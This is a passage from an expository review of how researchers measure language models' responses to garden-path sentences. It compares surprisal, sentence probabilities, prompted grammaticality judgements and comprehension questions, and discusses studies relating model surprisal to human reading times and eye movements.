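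If a model's errors guide the choice of material, writing fresh items solves part of the problem. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) tried out several families of problems on Claude Sonnet 5, kept the families that the model tended to fail, and drew new problems from them for the real test. None of the new problems had been chosen because of a chance result in the tryout. The families had still been chosen because a model found them hard, so the paper limits its conclusions to those families. Similarly, someone who tries out 20 constructions, keeps the five that caused the most errors and writes new sentences for them can estimate how much those five hurt performance, but not how often syntax causes trouble in general.

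## Measuring the response: probabilities, judgements and answers

For the lamb sentences, the experimenter can record any of four things: the probability of the whole sentence, the surprisal of the word "remained", the model's judgement of whether the sentence is grammatical, and its answer to a question about what happened. These can give different results for the same model, and researchers have disagreed for several years about which to trust.

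### Four measurements of one pair

The first two measurements come from the same numbers. These are invented surprisals, in bits, for every word of the pair:

| Word | Target | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The | 3 | 3 |
| girl | 8 | 8 |
| who | – | 5 |
| was | – | 3 |
| fed | 12 | 9 |
| the | 2 | 4 |
| lamb | 9 | 8 |
| remained | 8 | 4 |
| calm | 5 | 5 |
| **Whole sentence** | **47** | **49** |

The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Surprisals are logarithms, so they are added instead. Here the target is four times as probable as the control, even though "remained" is 16 times less probable in the target. Sentence probability is the wrong measure for this pair because it combines the garden-path effect with the effects of two extra words and of the differences at "fed", "the" and "lamb". It works better when the two sentences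 have the same length and differ in one word that makes one of them ungrammatical.

The surprisal of "remained" isolates the point at which the first reading fails, and there the garden-path effect is 4 bits.

For the judgement, the experimenter can ask "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?", followed by either the target or the control. The right answer is "yes" for both. A model that answers "no" only to the target has rejected a correct sentence, but it may have either misread the sentence or treated it as a typing error. Asking which of the two is better English is less useful, because both are correct and many people would also prefer the control.

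The comprehension question is "Did the girl feed the lamb?", and the right answer is "no" for both the target and the control. If a model repeatedly answers "yes" for the target and "no" for the control, it has misread the target. This is the most direct evidence of the four, but the question itself can cause errors because its wording may suggest the wrong reading to the model.

### The dispute over prompting

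Linguists routinely ask people whether sentences are grammatical, so asking a chatbot seems a natural test. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) tested ChatGPT and two versions of GPT-3, davinci2 and davinci3, in this way. They used 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, from eight areas of grammar, and asked each model about every sentence ten times.

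The models were right 57% of the time and answered "yes" 75% of the time. None of them beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences. Davinci3 had the strongest bias, answering "yes" 89% of the time. It accepted about 95% of the grammatical sentences but rejected only about one in six of the ungrammatical ones. Answers to the same sentence also varied, with nearly two in ten, on average, differing from the model's more frequent answer. Counting only the more frequent answer made the models more accurate on grammatical sentences and less accurate on ungrammatical ones, so random variation did not explain the errors. Dentella and colleagues took the results as evidence against claims that such models have a human-like command of language.

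Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, had already argued that this kind of test measures both whether a model has learned the grammar and whether it can report on it when asked. They tested six models, none newer than GPT-3.5, on 735 pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two sentences, then asked the models whether each sentence was good English, or which of the two was better.

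Comparing probabilities nearly always gave the highest accuracy. Models that could do the prompted task at all did better when given both sentences than when judging one at a time. Hu and Levy concluded that a failure under prompting does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge. They tried only three prompt wordings, without solved examples, so better prompts might have narrowed the gap.

In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) applied the same argument to Dentella and colleagues' material. They paired each of the 80 sentences with one that differed only in the grammatical feature under test. Davinci2 and davinci3 nearly always gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability, except with centre embedding, where people also did badly (47.1% correct).

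The reply also pointed out that people had pressed one key for "correct" and another for "not correct", while the models had answered freely. When the models received the instructions that people had seen, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in all but davinci2. But davinci2 and davinci3 still judged the sentences at close to chance, so the original prompt was only part of the problem. Two newer models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, scored higher than people against the original answer key. Parts of that key are debatable, since 43% of the participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the key marks as ungrammatical.

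The original team objected that people can judge a sentence without seeing a second one. They argued that if probability reflected grammaticality, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why no such threshold need exist. A sentence's probability depends on how likely people are to express its message, as well as on whether it is grammatical. GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons. Comparing the probabilities of two sentences reveals much about grammar only when the sentences express nearly the same message.

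In their English data, the models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of pairs. The researchers then broke up the pairs and ranked all the sentences together. Even with the best scoring formulas, which corrected for length, a random grammatical sentence outranked a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time (chance is 50%). This answers the objection about thresholds, but it also means the probability of a single sentence can't replace a judgement. The theory also doesn't predict which of the two lamb sentences should be more probable, because Hu and colleagues treat the choice between two correct phrasings as part of the message.

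### Newer models and better prompts

Results from larger models have weakened the case for always preferring probabilities. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open models, both by comparing probabilities and by questioning the models. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when probabilities were compared, and larger models did better when questioned.

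Both methods gave high accuracy, but they often disagreed about individual pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only about 0.25. Song and colleagues also tested whether a model's judgements draw on its own probabilities. If so, the judgements should match that model's probabilities better than those of a very similar model, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point. The researchers found no such advantage. A large model can therefore judge grammar well even when its judgements are not a report of its probabilities, although the team could not rule out a different result in larger commercial models.

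In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) found a case where prompting works much better. The study's 282 pairs differ only in which word carries the emphasis. For example, after the question "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is an odd one. Pasternak tested 17 models with 0.6 billion to 35 billion parameters.

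Comparing the probabilities of the two sentences was more accurate than chance in every model, and more accurate than prompting in the smaller ones. But when Gemma 4 31B was prompted to choose between the two sentences, it was right up to 95.3% of the time, far more often than when its probabilities were compared. Asking about one sentence at a time gave worse results.

Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely emphasise words unless asked, so both sentences are unlikely outputs and the difference between their probabilities is unreliable. Their low probability matters less when the model only has to read them. To test the idea, Pasternak replaced the capitals, bold type and italics with random symbols, which a model is even less likely to write. Accuracy fell for both methods, but less when the model chose between the two sentences. The number of cases in which this method significantly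 beat comparing probabilities rose from five to twelve.

Garden-path sentences are also uncommon in ordinary writing, so their probabilities may be similarly unreliable, though Pasternak did not test such sentences. The paper suggests that probabilities measure something like production, while prompts measure something like comprehension. If that is right, the two sides of the dispute were partly measuring different abilities, and a model could be strong in one and weak in the other.

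### Checking where the difference falls

A model may prefer the correct sentence of a pair for some reason other than the word that makes the other sentence wrong. Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, tested this in four base models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. This critical word is the pronoun in the pair "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". The researchers put both sentences of a pair into one prompt that labelled them correctly and another that labelled them the wrong way round. They then calculated how much of the difference in perplexity between the prompts came from the critical words. The perplexity of a single token is one divided by its probability, so a token with a probability of 1/16 has a perplexity of 16.

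The critical words explained at most half of the difference in the pronoun pairs, and in pairs such as "Amanda was respected by some waitresses" and the odd version with "picture" in place of "waitresses". They explained more of the difference, and sometimes all of it, in pairs that tested whether a sentence was ambiguous. A model's accuracy on a task did not depend on how much of the difference the critical words explained.

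Prins and colleagues conclude that the models use cues other than the expected linguistic ones. They may be right, but some spread is normal in a model that processes text from left to right, because changing one word changes the prediction for every later word. Small changes also add up in a measure that counts increases and decreases alike. In the invented figures for the lamb sentences, "remained" accounts for only 4 of the 10 bits by which the shared words differ, yet its higher surprisal is still a garden-path effect. A word-by-word check is most useful when it finds something unexpected, such as a large difference at the full stop or at a word that should not matter.

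### Garden paths in causal and masked models

Most chatbots run on causal models, which predict the next token. Masked models, such as BERT, learn to fill in a missing token from the text on both sides. In *Garden Path Recovery in Causal and Masked Language Models*, Baitalik and Datta (2026) compared the two types on 100 garden-path pairs: 41 NP/Z, 35 NP/S and 24 reduced relatives. For the masked models, they calculated pseudo-surprisal by hiding each token in turn and computing its surprisal from everything around it. They measured the garden-path effect at the disambiguating word for both types of model.

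Averaged over all three constructions, the effect was 3.09 in the causal models and 1.32 in the masked ones. Most of the gap came from NP/Z sentences, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods":

| Model | Type | Mean effect on NP/Z pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-medium | Causal | 6.50 |
| GPT-2 | Causal | 5.86 |
| RoBERTa-base | Masked | 4.33 |
| BERT-base-uncased | Masked | 3.33 |
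| DeBERTa-v3-base | Masked | −0.15 |

The averages for the two types on these pairs were 6.18 and 2.51. One likely reason for the gap is that a masked model already has "into the woods" available when it estimates the probability of "ran". This also means that the scores measure different things, so 4 points of surprisal are not equivalent to 4 points of pseudo-surprisal. Baitalik and Datta give the same caution and treat the result as a difference in profile.

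The sample of models is another weakness. Without DeBERTa, the masked average on NP/Z would be 3.83. Only two causal models, closely related to each other, remained after the researchers excluded two others whose scores contained suspicious repeated values. The results are better evidence about these five models, all small and several years old, than about the two designs in general.

Baitalik and Datta call what they measured "recovery", and they also examined the words after the disambiguating word. Both GPT-2 models still showed a clear effect when the scores included these words. But a return to normal surprisal by the end of a sentence does not prove that the model has recovered the right reading, because the last few words may be easy to predict under either reading.

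### Hidden probabilities, post-training and thinking

The choice of measurement often depends on what a company makes available. In 2023, OpenAI stopped providing probabilities for arbitrary tokens from one of its GPT-3.5 models, two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper. Song and colleagues tested only open models because most commercial models don't provide the necessary probabilities.

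Without access to the model's token probabilities, an experimenter can still estimate the probability of a "yes" by repeating the question, but this method is impractical for measuring a word's surprisal. A word with a probability of 1/256 would appear about four times in 1,000 attempts, and the experimenter would also need a way to make the model continue the sentence from the right point.

Where probabilities are available, they can also improve a prompted judgement. Katz asks a model to rate something from 1 to 5 and calculates the surprisal of each possible rating, instead of having the model write an answer. If the probability is spread over several ratings, the model is uncertain. This method can mislead when the same answer has several spellings, because a low probability for "Yes" may only mean that the model would have written "yes".

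Post-training changes the probabilities too, and its effect depends on the measurement. In Chen and Jumelet's test of 101 languages, the largest models' average accuracy by direct probability fell from 81.9% before post-training to 78.3% after it. Gemma 4 31B fell from 85.6% to 76.1% by direct probability, but only from 84.4% to 82.3% when the researchers asked it which sentence was correct. Someone who looked only at the probabilities would think that post-training had badly damaged the model's grammar.

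Thinking mode creates a further problem because the first words after the question begin the reasoning, so their probabilities are a poor guide to an answer that may come hundreds of words later. Chen and Jumelet avoided this by switching thinking off, so their results don't cover the models as many people use them.

Reasoning can also change a judgement for the worse. Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Explain-then-Process*, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, to think step by step and choose between these sentences:

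- Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes.
- A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes.

The first sentence is grammatical and the second is not, because "ever" has to fall within the scope of "only". The model paraphrased both sentences, judged both grammatical and chose the second as clearer. The researchers suspect that the paraphrases hid the relevant difference. On one Chinese question construction, GPT-3.5 got only 16.7% correct with step-by-step reasoning, when guessing would give 50%. Reasoning worked much better with a short explanation of the relevant rule, and GPT-4o reached 95.2% on a selection of difficult BLiMP pairs. These models are old, and the reasoning came from an instruction in the prompt instead of a built-in thinking mode, so the size of the effect may differ today.

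For a model in thinking mode, the safest approach is to record the final answer from each of several runs. An experimenter with access to the model's probabilities could also calculate the probability of each answer after the reasoning ends, but the result would apply only to that chain of reasoning.

### Which measurement suits which claim

| Claim | Suitable measurement |
|---|---|
| The model has learned a grammatical rule. | Probabilities of a grammatical sentence and a closely matched ungrammatical one |
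| The opening of the sentence made a different continuation more likely. | Surprisal at the disambiguating word, in target and control |
| The model can recognise a grammatical error when asked. | Prompted judgements of equal numbers of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences |
| The model misread the sentence. | Answers to the same comprehension question about target and control |
| The construction causes errors in use. | Final answers to the actual task, with the settings people use |

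A surprisal difference alone does not establish either of the last two claims. Suppose a model shows the 4-bit difference at "remained" but judges both lamb sentences grammatical and correctly answers "no" both times when asked whether the girl fed the lamb. The reduced relative has made one word less predictable without causing an error. Baitalik and Datta did not ask their models any questions about the sentences, so even the large effect in GPT-2-medium is not evidence that the model misread them.

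## Does model surprisal predict human reading difficulty?

Large reading experiments have found that model surprisal predicts one kind of human reading difficulty but fails badly for another. Surprisal entered psycholinguistics as part of a theory of human reading. If the theory is right, researchers can use a language model to calculate where people will struggle in a sentence without testing any readers. An evaluator might also hope to use surprisal to find where models make mistakes, but this use is almost untested.

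### Surprisal as a change of belief

Surprisal theory holds that the difficulty of a word is proportional to its surprisal:

difficulty(word) = k × −log₂ P(word | the words before it)

The constant k is the same for every word in every sentence. John Hale proposed the theory in 2001 and based it on grammar. As Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, Hale showed that surprisal measures how much probability a new word rules out. The start of a sentence allows many continuations and structures, each with some probability, and the next word eliminates most of them. If the remaining ones held a quarter of the total probability, the word's surprisal is −log₂(1/4), or 2 bits.

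Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, arrived at the same formula by treating reading as a change of belief. On this account, readers consider several interpretations at once and divide their confidence among them. Each new word shifts some of that confidence, and the shift is what takes effort. Levy measured its size with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(new ‖ old) = Σ new(x) × log₂(new(x) / old(x))

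Here x runs over every complete sentence, paired with its structure, that is still possible. "Old" and "new" are the reader's beliefs before and after the word. Levy proved that this sum equals the word's surprisal.

In the invented figures for the lamb sentences, a reader who has seen "The girl fed the lamb" gives a probability of 15/16 to the reading in which the girl does the feeding, and 1/16 to the reduced relative. "Remained" can't come next under the first reading and has a probability of 1/16 under the second, so its overall probability is 1/16 × 1/16, or 1/256, which is a surprisal of 8 bits. In the control, "who was" leaves only the relative clause, so "remained" has a probability of 1/16, or 4 bits. The garden-path effect is the 4-bit difference, which is exactly the size of the update that raises the reader's belief in the relative clause from 1/16 to certainty.

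The theory is appealing partly because it is simple. On this theory, rare words, unexpected meanings and unexpected structures all slow readers down for the same reason, and readers need no special procedure for repairing a misreading. The main rival theories include such a procedure, called reanalysis. They hold that a reader commits to one structure, or a few, and has to go back and build another when those fail. Both accounts predict that people will slow down at "remained", so the evidence that could distinguish them is the size of the slowdown.

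### From bits to milliseconds

Predicting that size requires knowing how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds to reading time. Huang and colleagues estimated this rate from 40 ordinary filler sentences, taken from news, magazines and fiction, which their 2,000 readers had seen among the test sentences. They fitted a regression that predicted each word's reading time from its surprisal, after allowing for its length, frequency and position. They then applied the same rate to the surprisals in the garden-path pairs and compared the predicted slowdowns with the observed ones. Estimating the rate from the garden-path sentences would have made the test too easy, because some rate will always reproduce an average slowdown.

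A surprising word can slow the reading of later words, so the regression also included the surprisals of the three preceding words. With surprisals from the smallest version of GPT-2, one extra bit added 1.12 milliseconds (ms) to the reading time of the word itself, 1.12 ms to that of the next word and 0.58 ms to that of the one after. An extra bit at "remained" therefore adds about 2.8 ms over the three-word region that the researchers examined, while an extra bit at the last word of the region adds only 1.1 ms.

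Timkey, Dillon and Linzen simplify this to 2 ms per bit. For reduced relatives such as the lamb sentence, GPT-2's surprisal over the three words is about 4 bits higher in the target than in the control, which predicts a slowdown of about 8 ms. People slowed down by more than 300 ms, nearly 40 times the predicted slowdown.

Other papers report that surprisal underpredicts the slowdown 10 to 30 times, using the same data. The ratio depends on the construction and on how many words the comparison covers. Huang and colleagues mostly report the single word after the disambiguating one, where the effects were usually largest. The way a team converts bits into milliseconds matters too. Yoshida and colleagues discarded reading times above 3,000 ms, whereas Huang and colleagues kept those up to 7,000 ms, and their regressions also differed. Their ratios for GPT-2 are about half as large:

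| Construction | Human slowdown on the word after the disambiguating word or error | Human slowdown ÷ predicted (Huang and colleagues) | Human slowdown ÷ predicted (Yoshida and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced relative | 202 ms | 31 | about 14 |
| NP/Z | 150 ms | – | about 7 |
| NP/S | 64 ms | 10 | about 5 |
| Agreement error | 57 ms | 7 | – |
| High attachment | 27 ms | 5 | – |

An agreement error is a mismatch between a subject and its verb, as in "the doctors stops". In high attachment, a relative clause describes the more distant of two nouns. For example, in "Janet charmed the executive of the assistants who decides almost everything", "who decides almost everything" describes the executive.

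A mistaken conversion rate could explain why every prediction is too small, but not why the predicted order of difficulty is wrong. People found reduced relatives hardest, then NP/Z, then NP/S. The models predicted similar slowdowns for all three, which would remain similar if multiplied by a larger rate.

Surprisal was also of limited use in predicting which sentences of a given type were hardest. The slowdown on individual NP/Z sentences ranged from 59 to 258 ms, and these differences were consistent enough between groups of readers to be real. Within each garden-path construction, surprisal explained at most about half of the consistent variation.

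The regression predicted reading difficulty much better on the fillers, but a version without surprisal did almost as well, so much of the apparent success on ordinary sentences came from word length and frequency. This weakens the argument that surprisal must be a roughly right account of reading difficulty because it does well on everyday text.

### Eye movements

Another drawback of that experiment's word-by-word display was that readers confused at "remained" could not look back at "fed", so the key-press time for "remained" combined the effort of recognising the word with the effort of repairing the sentence from memory.

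Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, separated the effects of prediction and sentence structure by showing people the same sentences in full and tracking their eye movements. They analysed data from 368 readers and computed 409 sets of surprisal estimates, using transformers, older recurrent networks, models trained on explicit sentence structure and models that forget some of the earlier words. As before, they used filler sentences to set the rates for converting surprisal into reading time.

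Most of the time, a reader's eyes move forward from a word to a later one. Sometimes they jump back to an earlier word, which researchers call a regression (unrelated to the statistical method). The team used four measures that distinguish these cases. The table gives the differences between target and control, averaged over the three garden-path constructions:

| Measure | What it records | Human difference | Largest model prediction |
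|---|---|---|---|
| Forward reading time | Time on the word before the eyes move forward | 17 ms | 12 ms |
| Regressions out | How often the eyes jump back from the word | 92% more often | 8% more often |
| Regressive gaze duration | Time on the word before the eyes jump back | 51 ms | 6 ms |
| Regressive go-past time | The same time plus all rereading, until the eyes pass the word | 313 ms | 29 ms |

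Surprisal predicted readers' slowdown fairly well when they carried on past the disambiguating word, but it predicted almost none of the extra time when they went back. The gap was even wider on the following word, where regressive go-past time rose by 584 ms and the largest prediction was again 29 ms. The one clear exception in forward reading was the word after the disambiguating word in reduced relatives, where people slowed down by 33 ms and GPT-2's surprisal predicted 11 ms.

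Timkey and colleagues conclude that surprisal captures the routine difficulty of reading an unexpected word but not the difficulty of noticing and correcting a misreading. On this view, a severe garden-path effect is an average over many readings that went smoothly and some that broke down, rather than a large delay that occurs every time.

The researchers calculated how high a better model's surprisals would have to be to account for the rereading. Even at a generous rate of 12.4 ms per bit, an effect of 419 ms, at the low end of the human range, would require a difference of about 34 bits between target and control. The model behind this rate assigned no word in the test sentences a surprisal above 25 bits. Even if a word went from perfectly predictable to 25 bits, the predicted effect would be only 310 ms.

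The researchers found that garden-path words took longer to read than filler words of the same surprisal. For words between 12 and 15 bits, regressive go-past time averaged 1,840 ms in the garden-path sentences and 802 ms in the fillers. Differences in word length and frequency did not account for the gap. Nor can it be explained by difficulty rising faster than surprisal, because no curve that gives one reading time for each surprisal value can fit both averages.

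The evidence that surprisal fails on rereading is stronger than the evidence that it succeeds on forward reading. The 95% interval for the forward slowdown runs from 6 to 27 ms, so quite different predictions would also have fit. The data were too noisy to show whether surprisal predicts which individual sentences slow people down. In many forward trials, readers may also never have adopted the wrong interpretation, or never noticed the conflict. If so, surprisal does well on forward trials partly because those readers were not repairing a misreading.

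### Limiting the number of interpretations

The results might still be compatible with surprisal theory if language models predict words differently from people. A model may be able to track many possible sentence structures at once, so that the correct one is still available at "remained", whereas a person who can track only one or two may have already discarded it.

Timkey, Dillon and Linzen studied this with recurrent neural network grammars, which build explicit parses (descriptions of a sentence's structure) as they predict words. This let them set how many parses a model kept after each word, from 1,000 down to one. They trained 20 of these models and tested them on the garden-path sentences from the SAP Benchmark.

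Models that kept fewer parses predicted larger garden-path effects, with a peak at two to ten parses. Models that kept only one parse were the exception and predicted the smallest effects, because that parse was often wrong in the control sentences too. Every predicted slowdown was far below the human one. On the filler sentences, unlike the garden-path sentences, surprisal fitted human reading times better when the models kept more parses. A fixed limit on human memory could not easily produce both results.

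In a more extreme test, the researchers removed every parse in which the girl was fed and kept only those in which she did the feeding. "Remained" is ungrammatical in the parses they kept. In the invented example, it would have zero probability and infinite surprisal. But neural networks assign every word some probability, and these networks assigned "remained" too much. The predicted effects grew but were still far too small to match human reading difficulty.

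This rules out a simple limit on parallel interpretations as the explanation, at least for this kind of model. Readers may still be reanalyzing the sentence, or their predictions may differ from the models' in some other way. For instance, people may assign a much lower probability to an ungrammatical word than the models do.

Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen (2022), in *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty*, hypothesized that people pay more attention to structure than models do. They therefore weighted the predictability of a word's grammatical role separately from the predictability of the word itself. This increased the predicted effects, but they were still about ten times too small.

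### Training a model on human reading times

Yoshida and colleagues took a more direct route. Instead of looking for an existing model that matched people, they trained GPT-2 to produce surprisals that matched human reading times on garden-path sentences. They tested it on sentences that shared neither the ambiguous verb nor the words of the disambiguating region with the training set. On the word after the disambiguating one, the smallest GPT-2 improved as follows:

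| Construction | Share of human slowdown before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced relative | 7% | 73% |
| NP/S | 19% | 83% |
| NP/Z | 15% | 73% |

The trained model also ranked the three constructions correctly. Learning partly carried over between constructions. After training on reduced relatives alone, the model's predicted slowdown rose from 9.6 to 51.5 ms for NP/S and from 18.1 to 48.9 ms for NP/Z. Training also improved its fit to reading times on three collections of ordinary text. It became worse at predicting text, but its accuracy on the BLiMP grammar pairs fell only from 82% to 80%.

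A language model can have surprisals that come close to human garden-path effects, so the failure of existing models does not prove that no model could succeed. But this does not show that people's predictions resemble the trained model's, because the training used the kind of data that the theory is supposed to explain.

Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, turns this worry into a proof. Take any pattern of difficulty d, and define a language model by:

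P(word | context) = 2^(−d(word)) / Z

Suppose d(word) is a word's reading difficulty in a given context, and a language model assigns the word probability 2^(−d(word))/Z, where Z makes the probabilities in that context add up to one. The word's surprisal is then d(word) + log₂ Z, which is its difficulty plus a constant for that context. Under mild mathematical conditions, every possible pattern of reading times matches the surprisals of some language model. The theory that surprisal predicts reading difficulty can therefore be wrong only if something other than the reading times determines which model to use.

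Researchers used to assume that the right model for predicting reading difficulty was the one that best predicts ordinary text. They could choose that model without looking at any reading times. Cotterell argues that the evidence has undermined this assumption, and that researchers should instead derive the model from independent facts about readers, such as the limits of their memory.

Yoshida and colleagues share the concern but point to a case where their method failed. Readers take longer over "attacked" in "The reporter that the senator attacked" than in "The reporter that attacked the senator". The usual explanation is that they must retrieve "the reporter" from memory at the verb. Training on such pairs reproduced at most 22% of the slowdown and mostly worsened the fit to ordinary text. Cotterell replies that this shows a practical limit of one training method, which a stronger method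 might overcome.

The eye-tracking data would be a harder test for the trained models. If training raised surprisal enough to account for all the rereading, the model would probably predict too much slowing when readers move forward. Yoshida and colleagues trained and tested only on word-by-word reading times, which mix forward reading with rereading.

Even a perfect fit to human reading data might explain little. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) argue in *surprisal is Not a Theory* that neural language models are too opaque for their surprisals to reveal much about how people make predictions. This objection is especially strong for a network adjusted to reproduce human data.

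### Measuring only the change in structure

In the invented example, "remained" had a surprisal of 8 bits in the target, but only 4 bits came from changing the structure of the sentence. The other 4 came from the choice of "remained" over other possible verbs, such as "was" or "looked". Surprisal adds the two parts together, but *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (Zhou, Stanojević and Hale, 2026) proposes that garden-path difficulty depends only on the structural part.

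They trained a parser that assigns a probability to every possible structure for a sentence, including the words still to come. It sees the upcoming words as blanks, much as the readers saw dashes. The researchers compared its probabilities before and after each word, using a family of measures called Rényi divergences:

D_α(new ‖ old) = 1/(α − 1) × log Σ new(y)^α × old(y)^(1−α)

Here y runs over structures without their words. As α approaches 1, the formula becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Larger values of α give more weight to the most probable structures.

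Of the measures Zhou and colleagues compared, only syntactic belief update ranked the three constructions in the same order of difficulty as human readers did. Ordinary surprisal predicted about the same difficulty for the reduced relatives, which people found hardest, as for the NP/S sentences, which they found easiest. Higher values of α matched the human results more closely. Zhou and colleagues suggest that readers respond mainly to changes in the interpretations they consider most likely and may not keep track of the unlikely ones at all.

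The new measure still predicted slowdowns that were too small, especially when the researchers used ordinary sentences to set the rate for converting it to reading time. It was also no better than the alternatives at predicting which sentences within a construction were hardest. This may be because sentences with the same construction involve nearly the same change of structure.

The correct ranking is encouraging but weak evidence, because a random ordering of three constructions would be correct one time in six. The researchers also report that in early trials, other ways of drawing the structures and measuring the change often failed to match the human pattern. The measure needs to be tested on constructions that were not used to develop it.

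Other replacements for surprisal have done worse. Vrazitulis, McCurdy and Vasishth tested five of them on the SAP reading times in *Surprisal Outperforms Other Automatically Computable Predictive Metrics*. One was surprisal computed with an imperfect memory of the context. The others estimated the difficulty caused by linking distant words or confusing similar ones, and some added a count of how much a parser had to revise its analysis. None consistently beat plain surprisal, and where surprisal fell short, they tended to fall further short. The study did not test syntactic belief update. Surprisal explains garden-path difficulty poorly, but few measures do better, and none has yet predicted the full size of the effect without being fitted to garden-path reading times.

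### Larger models fit people less well

Cotterell questions the assumption that better prediction of text brings a model closer to human readers. That assumption once had good support. As language models improved, their surprisals at first matched reading times more closely, but the trend later reversed. According to *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026), Oh and Schuler found in 2023 that the fit improved until models had trained on about 2 billion words, then worsened. Larger models also fitted worse than smaller ones.

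The best-supported explanation is that large models are trained on so much text that they can predict unusual names and technical terms that would slow most people down. Their surprisal for these rare words is too low, so they underestimate how long people spend on them. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading* (2026) adds that larger models also tend to overestimate reading times for function words such as "of" and "the".

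A simpler explanation would be that large models had seen the test passages during training. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) examined this possibility, and Cotterell reports that the effect persisted in models whose training data excluded those passages. The pattern extends beyond reading times to brain scans, as Lin and Schuler (2025) found in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*.

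One challenge concerns which of a transformer's stacked layers researchers use to measure surprisal. They usually use the last, but Cotterell describes a 2025 study by Kuribayashi and others in which the middle layers of larger models still matched human reading times well. Large models may therefore contain information that fits human reading but doesn't reach their final predictions. Timkey and colleagues doubt that using earlier layers would help with garden paths, because early layers best fitted the early measures of reading, while the failure they found concerns rereading, which comes later.

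As of late 2026, the finding has held up across several model families, but its cause is not settled. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading*, which studies Chinese, raises the possibility that the trend differs between kinds of text. Most of the evidence comes from fairly small open models, and the largest in the eye-tracking study had 12 billion parameters.

The same trend appeared in the garden-path sentences themselves. In the eye-tracking study, models with more parameters and more training data predicted smaller garden-path effects, which put their predictions further from the effects measured in people. This does not establish that larger models misread fewer of these sentences, because surprisal alone does not show which interpretation a model reached.

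### Choosing test items

The sentences that slow people down most aren't necessarily the ones that models misread. Reading time is an unreliable predictor even of people's own mistakes. In the SAP Benchmark, reduced relatives caused the largest slowdowns, yet readers did worse on questions about NP/Z sentences, answering 37.2% correctly compared with 44.1% for reduced relatives. A reader who slows down may be repairing a misreading that a faster reader might keep. Which constructions are hard also differs between models and people, as Amouyal and colleagues found with double centre embedding.

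The other obvious approach is to calculate surprisal from the model under test and pick sentences where it is high at the disambiguating word. This would work if a model's surprisal on a sentence predicted its own errors on that sentence. None of the studies in this section tested whether a model understood what a sentence meant, so they cannot show such a link. The nearest evidence comes from Song and colleagues, who found that a model's probabilities and its prompted judgements often disagreed about the same pair of sentences. However, those judgements were about grammar, and a model may judge a sentence grammatical but still misunderstand it.

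Surprisal at "remained" could plausibly correlate with the model's errors either positively or negatively. High surprisal may mean that the model had adopted the wrong reading, which would make an error more likely, but it may also mean that the model detected the conflict and could begin to correct it. Low surprisal is just as ambiguous. The model may have allowed for the relative clause from the start, or it may have treated "remained" as a writer's mistake and kept the reading in which the girl feeds the lamb.

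The missing study would be fairly easy to run with an open model. For each pair, the experimenter would measure the model's garden-path effect in bits and ask comprehension questions repeatedly to measure how much more often the model misreads the target than the control. The experimenter would then check whether pairs with larger garden-path effects also have larger differences in error rate.

Surprisal and errors have to be compared within each construction. Otherwise, one construction with high surprisal and many errors could create a correlation even if surprisal did not predict which sentences within a construction cause errors. Twenty-four pairs per construction, as in the SAP Benchmark, would probably be too few to detect a modest relationship. However, human reading times already exist for each of the benchmark's sentences, so researchers could use those sentences to test whether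 human slowdown or the model's own surprisal better predicts the model's errors.

Until someone runs that study, a test set should include sentences from the whole range of surprisal and human difficulty. Keeping only the sentences with the highest surprisal would exclude any that the model misreads without a large rise in surprisal, and keeping only those that people find hard would exclude any failures specific to models.

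## Which constructions make models misread a sentence

In the broadest test of whether models misread difficult sentences, Amouyal and colleagues (2026) asked people and 31 models the same comprehension questions. GPT-5, set to low thinking effort, correctly answered 46.8% of the questions about garden-path sentences and 93.7% of those about double centre embedding, interference and depth charges.

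The control sentences indicate that some garden paths do make models misread, mainly when the models do little thinking first, but that many of the errors come from questions the sentences do not clearly answer. The two figures above therefore overstate how often garden paths mislead a model that reads nearly everything else correctly.

### Scores on targets and controls

The human participants, all native English speakers, saw each word for 400 ms, followed by a blank screen for 100 ms. They then had five seconds to answer one question, and late answers counted as wrong. After two practice items, each person saw only one test sentence, because people who read several garden paths learn to expect them. Ten people saw each combination of sentence and question, which gave 5,380 answers. There were 45 item sets for NP/Z garden paths, 24 for interference and 40 for each of the other constructions.

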